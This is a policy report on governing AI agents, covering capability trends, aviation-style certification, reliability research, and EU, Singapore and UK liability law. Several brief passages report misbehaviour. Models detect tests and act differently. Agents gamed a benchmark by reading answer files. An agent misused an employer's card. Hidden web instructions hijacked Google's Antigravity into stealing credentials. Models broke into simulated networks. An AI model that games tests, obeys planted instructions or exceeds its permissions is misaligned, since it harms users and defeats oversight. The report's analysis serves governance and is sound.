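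The claim also assumes that AI won't overtake human teams by ordinary means first. Developers could train a system with superhuman strategic ability using larger computers and human researchers, without any self-improvement. The word "discontinuity" also suggests a visible break, which may never come. AI Futures Project expects self-improvement but no discontinuity, because even explosive growth is smooth when measured closely enough. It adds that smooth growth can still be dangerously steep. If that is right, a government that waits for a visible break before acting could wait too long.

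Ordinary governance can be useful whether or not AI gains superhuman strategic ability, because liability rules will still make companies more careful with the many agents that lack it. The stronger claim that ordinary governance is enough to keep people in control without a technical breakthrough depends on human teams matching AI, at least in the skills an agent would need to get past the limits placed on it.

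### What current systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

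The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. A 27-hour horizon also doesn't make a model dependable, since by definition the model fails half the tasks of that length.

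Models do much worse when the work requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a similar pattern, with faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

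The research group Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects and require a model to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The best models scored 65% in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan to have AI systems audit one another.

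These results support Narayanan and Kapoor on planning and judgement, the skills that would make an agent resemble an intelligence service. The results on breaking into computers count against them. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberate way in, in every completed run and without human help. Until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so, no model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

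The models had real advantages because the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching. The test therefore provides strong evidence about fixed barriers but little about monitoring or circuit breakers, which might have caught an intruder within those five hours. But it weakens one of the assumptions AI Futures Project listed, that only a state will devote great resources to a single target, because if $50 can buy hours of expert attack, even a furniture wholesaler may be worth attacking.

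The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. Models are improving fastest at tasks with checkable answers, and breaking into a system is one of them, because a password either works or doesn't. An agent may therefore learn to get past technical limits well before it can run a long deception or plan a research project. The condition that limits hold could then fail while AI is still worse than people at most jobs.

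Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, as the claim about keeping pace requires. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some evidence that better models make people faster. In a pilot, participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But this result only compares human-AI teams with each other. Whether people keep pace depends on how those teams compare with the newer model working alone, and on whether the people in them still understand what it is doing.

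### Signs of self-improvement

Evidence on Narayanan's condition came four months after the keynote. METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

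AI could speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes whether AI will soon automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He changed his mind strongly on the first question and moderately on the second. For the acceleration to continue, better models must supply more research labour, that labour must increase the total research effort, and that effort must produce still better models.

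The middle step could fail because researchers also need computers to run experiments. If experiments take up a third of a project's time and nobody can shorten them, even instantaneous thinking would make the project only three times as fast. Davidson notes that research has already sped up about twofold without hitting such a limit. This rules out the most pessimistic estimates of the limit, but research could still hit it later.

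Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. A government that relies on ordinary governance only until AI improves itself needs to know when that is happening, but the companies it would have to restrain hold the best evidence.

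## Aviation certification and accident investigation

Aviation regulators also rely on companies for most of their evidence, yet flying on a large airliner has become extremely safe. That makes aviation a favourite model for people who want to govern AI agents by ordinary means. Its safety record depends on a series of separate checks that begin before a manufacturer delivers the first aircraft of a design and continue until an airline scraps the last one.

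### From type certificate to grounding order

The process starts with type certification, in which a regulator approves a design. This is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The regulator and the manufacturer agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that if a design is too new for the existing rules, the FAA has to find another way to judge it. This can take years. The firm quotes the chair of a congressional subcommittee complaining that no electric air taxi had a type certificate yet.

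No regulator issues type certificates for general-purpose AI agents, so developers can sell them without one. Developers test their models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some of them, but these tests don't result in regulatory approval.

A type certificate covers only the design, so each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. The airline has to keep the aircraft in that condition and can't make major changes without approval. For an agent, the equivalent would be approval of a single installation: one version of a model with a particular set of instructions, tools and permissions. Careful companies check this themselves, but there is no general certificate for it, and the furniture wholesaler could give its payments agent a new tool without outside approval.

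Airline pilots need a licence, a further qualification for the type of aircraft they fly, and regular tests in a simulator. The nearest equivalent would be a licence for the people who set an agent's permissions and respond to its alerts, but no such licence exists.

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers must also report a long list of mishaps, including many that hurt nobody. EU law generally gives them 72 hours to do so. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The travel agent that tried the employer's card would have had a near miss if the bank had declined the payment. Most deployers would not have to report it, although some new laws require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents.

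After a crash, an independent body investigates. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA and often criticises it. Under international rules, the sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent future accidents, and courts deal with blame and compensation separately. The investigators can demand wreckage, flight recorders and company documents. No permanent body has comparable powers over AI agents, and even METR's study of Anthropic depended on the company's cooperation.

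A regulator can ground every aircraft of a type, even before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Developers can often shut down every copy of an agent, unless they have published its weights, but a regulator's legal power to order this is much less settled than in aviation.

### One in a billion

Rules for large passenger aircraft require catastrophic failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, to be "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean that each type of catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall aim is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

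No manufacturer could prove by flying that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Under the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in N trials. If the true failure rate were exactly one in N, the chance of completing 3N trials without a failure would be (1 − 1/N)³ᴺ, which is close to e⁻³, or about 5%. For a rate of one in a billion hours, the test would have to last three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete it.

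Manufacturers therefore rely on analysing the design. Suppose an aircraft loses a vital function only if three computers fail in the same hour, and each computer fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a billion hours (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). Engineers can check one computer's failure rate with about 3,000 hours of testing.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the three computers fail independently, since a shared power supply or software bug could disable them all at once. The FAA's fail-safe principle, summarised in the article *AC 25.1309-1*, requires designers to assume that a system will fail on any given flight, however unlikely that is. The calculation also depends on people's judgement. The FAA's draft circular *System Design and Analysis* (2022) describes its methods as a supplement to the engineering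 and operational judgement that any proof of safety depends on.

Software doesn't wear out, so instead of asking for a failure rate, as they do for a pump, regulators expect developers to trace critical code to written requirements and to test it more rigorously the more harm a fault could do. This approach works poorly for a large language model because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and an engineer can't point to the part that implements "do not pay forged invoices".

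That leaves testing, which is slow for an agent even when the target is modest. To show that its agent mishandles fewer than one payment in 10,000, the wholesaler would need 30,000 payments in a row without a failure. At 80 payments a day, this would take 375 working days, or about a year and a half. If the agent made one mistake, the total would rise to about 47,000 payments. The developer would probably have replaced the model before the trial ended, and the wholesaler would have to start again.

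The wholesaler could test faster by using old or invented invoices, but it would have to watch for two problems. The first is that the trials may not be independent. If an engineer makes 30,000 test invoices by changing the dates and amounts on 300 originals, and the agent treats all versions of an original alike, the test contains only 300 independent trials. A perfect score would show only that the agent fails less than once in 100.

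The trials also have to resemble real use. An agent that gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong can still pass 30,000 trials if the test includes no such invoices. If one real invoice in 500 is in a foreign currency, that agent will fail 20 times as often as the wholesaler's target allows. Fraudsters make this worse because they look for cases the test left out. Some models can also detect tests and behave differently during them.

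The wholesaler can make the problem easier by copying aviation's method. Suppose the agent pays one forged invoice in 100, and the bank's check of the account holder's name misses one forgery in 100. If the two fail independently, only one forgery in 10,000 gets through, and about 300 suitable trials of each would be enough to support the estimate. But a good forger may open an account in the supplier's name and fool both. A second copy of the same model, used as a checker, would help even less, since it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

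Unlike the rest of an aircraft, the pilot is not certified by design analysis. A new airline pilot has perhaps a few hundred to a couple of thousand hours of experience, far too few to prove a tiny failure rate. It is reasonable to ask why an AI agent should have to meet a higher standard. One reason is that regulators have a century of experience of how human pilots fail, which applies fairly well to the next pilot but much less well to the next AI model. Another is that airlines put two pilots in the cockpit, and two people with different lives and training are less likely to share a blind spot than two copies of a model.

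### Tests of agents' reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to apply the approach of aviation and other safety-critical industries to AI agents. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued publicly that unreliability slows the adoption of AI. To guard against bias, the team chose its measures before running the experiments.

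The 12 measures fall into four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated attempts at a task produce the same result, use a similar mix of actions, take those actions in the same order, and cost about the same. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data arrives in a different format, or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether that confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right (discrimination), and how it does on the Brier score, which combines the two. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results when it does.

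The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 other airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answers in the marking key. Each agent tried each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

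The main finding is that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability, as Narayanan's keynote described. On the GAIA benchmark, Princeton University's *Provider: Google* shows accuracy rising from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the overall reliability score rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. That score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

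An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of its attempts that succeed. Over five attempts, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so consistency alone is no reason to trust an agent. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80. Scores for all 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87. An earlier version of the study reported lower scores because its formula mistakenly gave a task zero whenever its five results were not all the same.

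Agents were also poor at recognising their own failures. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This matters a great deal for the wholesaler, which wants the agent to pay easy invoices and pass doubtful ones to a person. Newer models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, but wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation.

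These tests fall far short of aviation's standard of proof. By the rule of three, an agent that completed all 26 airline tasks perfectly would have shown only that it fails less than about 11% of the time, even if the tasks were a fair sample of real ones. Repeating the tasks would show whether the agent is consistent but would add little evidence about new requests. In the GAIA tests, researchers also found that agents could read the answers in a file that came with the task, and that they often went straight to websites that listed the answers. The researchers closed these routes before publishing the final results, but a certifier would have to look for such shortcuts in every new test.

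In a blog post about an earlier version of *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unreliability stops mattering. Demonstrating this would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy. They note that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the current trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last. Their expectation is a reasonable guess, but their data cannot establish it. The study also does not cover the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

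A failure rate means little until people agree on what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and under what conditions it will work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that all three are unclear for general-purpose agents. The same model can also be much more consistent on some tasks than on others. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. But a deployer can settle all three questions by narrowing the job. The wholesaler, for example, can say quite precisely what a correct payment is. Aviation's example therefore favours approving an agent for a particular use over approving the model in general.

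### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators are taking this narrow approach to their own use of AI. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 0 systems process information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems can act automatically while a person oversees them. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

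An applicant has to state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and show that the training data represents those conditions, that the system can handle unusual inputs and that someone will monitor it in service. The human role also has to be realistic, because EASA doesn't consider it enough to put a person "in the loop". A software tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks everything it produces, a concession that would suit many agents. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk.

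EASA's general rules are still unfinished. Its November 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, to fit the framework to each branch of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA applies its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. It began exploring Level 3 only in a June 2026 draft. According to EASA's announcement (2026), Level 3 systems could work with the human user at a distance or absent.

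The FAA also proceeds case by case. According to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, the agency prefers to learn from specific uses rather than regulate every possibility in advance. A US transport department report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still finds uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. An industry standard might help, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026 for one.

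Regulators are open to machine learning in limited roles, mainly where the trained network stays fixed after approval and a person or another system can catch its mistakes. They have no settled way to approve a component that chooses its own steps across open-ended tasks, though they can still govern one by refusing to approve it. But businesses already use agents in work that no certifier supervises, and an aviation-style rule would require many of them to stop using agents until there was enough evidence of safety.

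### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a regulator with the power to refuse certification can approve a dangerous design. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the tail, but the software still acted on the reading from a single sensor.

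Boeing's safety analysis rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. That rating made a single sensor seem acceptable, whereas a catastrophic rating would have called for more than one. Boeing was relying on the pilots to make up for the lack of a backup, but it had left MCAS out of their manual.

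The FAA had delegated much of the checking. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and often the expertise to examine everything itself. Boeing, which employed the people doing this work, was under pressure to compete with Airbus and to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Different FAA officials received different pieces of information about MCAS, and those assessing it lacked complete information about the final version.

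On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and Boeing began work on new software. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure and killed 157 people, bringing the total deaths to 346.

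China grounded the aircraft the next day and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March. It lifted its grounding order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to limit how often it could act, and the FAA required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator.

In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules for delegation and addressed changes made during development. FAA's *N 8110.120* describes a requirement that officials assess, at several checkpoints during certification, whether a change has made a system novel or unusual. An equivalent for agents would require a fresh review when a deployer adds a tool or widens a permission. The reforms did not fix every problem, however. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft.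 Nobody died, but investigators found serious failures in both Boeing's manufacturing and the FAA's oversight.

The MAX case shows that certification can miss dangers, particularly when the company knows far more than the regulator. Certifying AI would have the same weakness, and governments may need to rely even more on developers' expertise. The case also shows why aviation has several layers of protection. Testing and analysis failed to predict what the aircraft would do, but the crashes were obvious, the evidence from both pointed to the same system, and regulators could ground every MAX. Several national regulators could act without waiting for the FAA.

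If an agent made small errors at thousands of companies, there would be no crash site to show investigators that the errors were connected. An AI developer might also replace a model several times in a year, and Indonesian investigators took almost a year to publish their final report on the Lion Air crash. Investigators would need developers to preserve the old version and deployers to keep its logs. Even then, running the agent again might not reproduce the accident. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar actions on each attempt but take them in a different order, so investigators might have to repeat the task thousands of times to see the same failure once.

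## Product and deployment law in the EU and Singapore

Few products need the kind of approval an airliner does. A toaster manufacturer checks its own design against safety rules, inspectors test a few toasters already on sale, and a court can make the manufacturer pay if one starts a fire. The European Union now takes a similar approach to AI agents, with safety duties in its AI Act and compensation rules in its revised Product Liability Directive. Singapore has published guidance for organisations that use agents. Both the EU and Singapore have to divide responsibility between the company that makes an agent and the company that uses it.

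Suppose a company that runs twelve care homes uses an agent to order food and supplies. A software firm sells the agent, which it built on a language model from a large AI developer. One week the agent makes two mistakes. It orders 3,000 boxes of disposable gloves instead of 300, which costs the care company an extra €16,200 because the supplier doesn't take returns. It also replaces an out-of-stock soup with one containing peanuts, and a resident with a severe allergy ends up in hospital.

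### Risk classes in the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its other duties to "high-risk" systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a product that certain EU safety laws already cover, or a safety component of one, such as part of a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement and essential services.

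Ordering soup is in neither group, so the high-risk duties don't apply to the purchasing agent, even though its mistake put someone in hospital. The class depends much more on what the system is for than on how much power it has, so an agent that can spend €200,000 a week is in the same class as a program that drafts shopping lists.

The software firm, which the Act calls the provider, can't avoid the duties just by adding a disclaimer. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses consistently in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A firm can easily do this if it sells an agent only for buying supplies, but probably can't if it sells one for any office task.

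The care company could also change the agent's class on its own by having the agent rank applicants for nursing jobs. That would be an employment use, and the care company would take over the provider's duties. Under a 2026 amendment, the software firm would then have to share technical documents and known faults and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

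None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The same amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Other parts of the Act are in force, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August. Under those rules, if the agent emails a sales clerk about soup, the clerk should be able to tell that the sender is an AI system.

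If its model is among the most capable, the AI developer must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as loss of control and help with cyberattacks. These are risks to the whole EU market or to society, so they don't include a loss as small as 2,700 surplus boxes of gloves.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that even the high-risk duties would suit agents poorly. A high-risk system must be accurate, robust and consistent, but many of an agent's tasks have no right answer against which to measure accuracy. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid, for instance, has to weigh efficiency against fairness. The Act's version of robustness relies mainly on backups and fail-safes, which help when a component breaks but do little when a working agent chooses a bad way to reach its goal.

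They illustrate the problem with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

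The objection about accuracy seems weaker for purchasing than for housing aid, because the care company can say in advance what a correct glove order is. Live fish are harder to deal with because, although they are obviously the wrong stock for a vending machine, hardly anyone would have thought to test for them.

The Act's duties are lightest for deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and must build in the oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must appoint competent people, keep logs and monitor the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to implement the specified measures. If the purchasing agent were high-risk, the software firm could supply a setting that holds every food substitution for a cook's approval, and the care company might be free to switch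 that setting off. The firm could partly close this gap by requiring the setting in its instructions for use, which deployers must follow.

Criminals can also misuse agents, either by running their own or by hijacking someone else's. Attackers hid instructions on a website that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code. A dishonest supplier could hide a line on its product page that tells purchasing agents to choose its soup. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist such interference, but Gardhouse and colleagues complain that its examples concentrate on tampering with data, models or single inputs. The hidden line would probably count as a tampered input, but the examples fit less well if the supplier's own agent persuades the care company's agent to accept slightly worse terms every week, since each message could look harmless.

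Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that agents will mostly benefit people who can afford good ones and know how to use them. The Act relies mainly on encouragement to address this, such as voluntary codes and easier access to supervised testing for small companies. A family-run care home with a cheap agent may well get worse prices than a large chain. That would be unfair, but distributing a product's benefits has never been an aim of product safety law, and competition or social policy seems better suited to it.

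Self-regulation is a more serious weakness. In most cases no authority approves a high-risk system before it goes on sale. The provider decides which class the system belongs to, which duties follow and whether it has met them. Committees drawn largely from industry write the technical standards, which explain how to measure accuracy but not how much is enough. The classes can be hard to apply even for experts, who couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI in a March 2023 study, though lawmakers had not yet settled the final text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, but Meta has not. Under the code, developers choose and justify their own safeguards.

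Authorities can demand documents, inspect premises, order recalls and impose fines, but they may lack the staff to do so, and inspectors are unlikely to catch mistakes. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had about 125 employees in late 2025, and only some of them worked on safety or compliance. METR, which concentrates on risks from agents, had 30. The AI Office paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, while METR offered between $200,000 and $340,000. Private lawsuits can't make up for this, because the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue under it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is nonetheless investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by agents.

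### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The resident in hospital would rely on the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems among the products the directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company counts as the manufacturer if it develops an agent or sells one under its own brand, and that it can't use a contract clause to defeat a victim's claim. The resident could therefore sue the software firm. The AI developer might also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

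The resident would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect. A single wrong order might not make the agent defective, but ignoring allergy records probably would if the agent was sold to care homes.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Unlike a toaster, an agent can change its behaviour after sale. It might learn from its first few months of use, for example, that substitutions save money. Courts applying the new Directive must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer also loses the old defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that this includes defects caused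 by a failure to provide security updates.

The resident will also have trouble getting evidence, because the agent's logs are probably on the software firm's computers. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts must be able to order companies to present evidence in a form people can understand. If the firm withholds relevant evidence after such an order, the court presumes the agent was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the resident shows the claim is likely true. The firm can rebut these presumptions.

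One remaining defence could matter a great deal for agents. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A software firm might try this argument whenever an agent did something unexpected. The argument looks weak in the soup case, since everyone knows that agents make such mistakes, but stronger for behaviour nobody has seen before. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence and Germany will keep it, so two people with the same injury could get different results.

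The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data, and damage to property, except property used only for work. It doesn't cover the €16,200 for the gloves because it compensates only human beings and excludes purely financial losses. Even an individual who lost savings through an agent would have to seek compensation under another law. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear any resulting losses.

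The care company would have to rely on its contract with the software firm, and software contracts often cap what the seller must pay. A proposed AI liability directive would have made it easier to prove negligence in non-contractual claims, including those brought by companies, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act doesn't help the care company either, because it provides no compensation. Stanciuc describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a centre-right member replied that the Act already provided a full rulebook.

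The Directive also takes effect only through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expected Germany's new rules to apply on time. But Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

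People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. An injured resident in Austria may therefore have to rely on the old law until parliament implements the directive, while one in Croatia can use the new law. The new rules cover only products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so the old rules would generally apply if the care company started using the agent in November 2026.

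### Singapore's limits in advance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first framework designed specifically for agents. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them.

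Limiting risk in advance involves choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's powers, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). The care company could let its agent reorder familiar products from approved suppliers, cap each order at twice the usual quantity, and require a cook to approve any change of food. The cap would have stopped the glove order and the cook would probably have stopped the soup, without anyone having to predict why the agent might go wrong.

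This approach suits agents better than the AI Act's classes, because it concerns the deployer's own decisions and applies to any use. But a careless care company can ignore the framework. It also gives the resident no new right to compensation, so a claim would depend on ordinary law such as negligence. A court might still use the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done, which would give companies another reason to follow it.

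### A responsible entity for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring a company to accept responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives before the government can authorise it for the roads. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the manufacturer or software developer, and it must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but must take over when the car signals them to. A vehicle with nobody ready to take over needs a licensed operator. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

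A similar law for purchasing agents would identify the software firm as responsible before the agent placed its first order, and an insurer would pay the resident without waiting for the companies to settle their dispute. This would clearly be better for victims, but the law would be harder to apply fairly than it is for self-driving cars. One company usually controls how a self-driving car drives, and the authorisation can specify where and in what conditions it may do so. The care company, by contrast, chooses its agent's suppliers, budget and tools, so the software firm would have to answer for settings it never saw. A regulator could address this by authorising each configuration separately, or by licensing deployers as Britain plans to license operators.

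Neither the EU nor Singapore requires this for purchasing agents, nor does Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain has left existing regulators to govern AI where people use it, and calls for updated law on agents. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the rules for self-driving vehicles are insufficient for the wider range of AI-controlled machines, and recommends mandatory testing and certification, along with clearer liability.

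### Does the chain of control break?

One view is that existing law can adapt through interpretation. Courts have already ruled on automated orders that went wrong. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price after a fault at a Singapore exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the price was an obvious mistake. No person had agreed to the individual trades, so Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the knowledge of the programmer who wrote the software, and the exchange lost.

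Ning and Ding reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that agents that adapt after sale break the chain of control on which product law relies. *Quoine* gives them some support. The judges in that case could look to the programmer because the program was deterministic and did only what the programmer had written, whereas nobody wrote a rule telling the care company's agent to order 3,000 boxes of gloves.

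Even so, the law can handle the glove order without much difficulty. The care company authorised the agent to place orders, so it would probably have to pay the supplier. If a court needed to know what the buyer intended, it could look to the people who set the agent's task and limits. The care company and the software firm can then argue about their contract, as businesses do over any faulty purchase.

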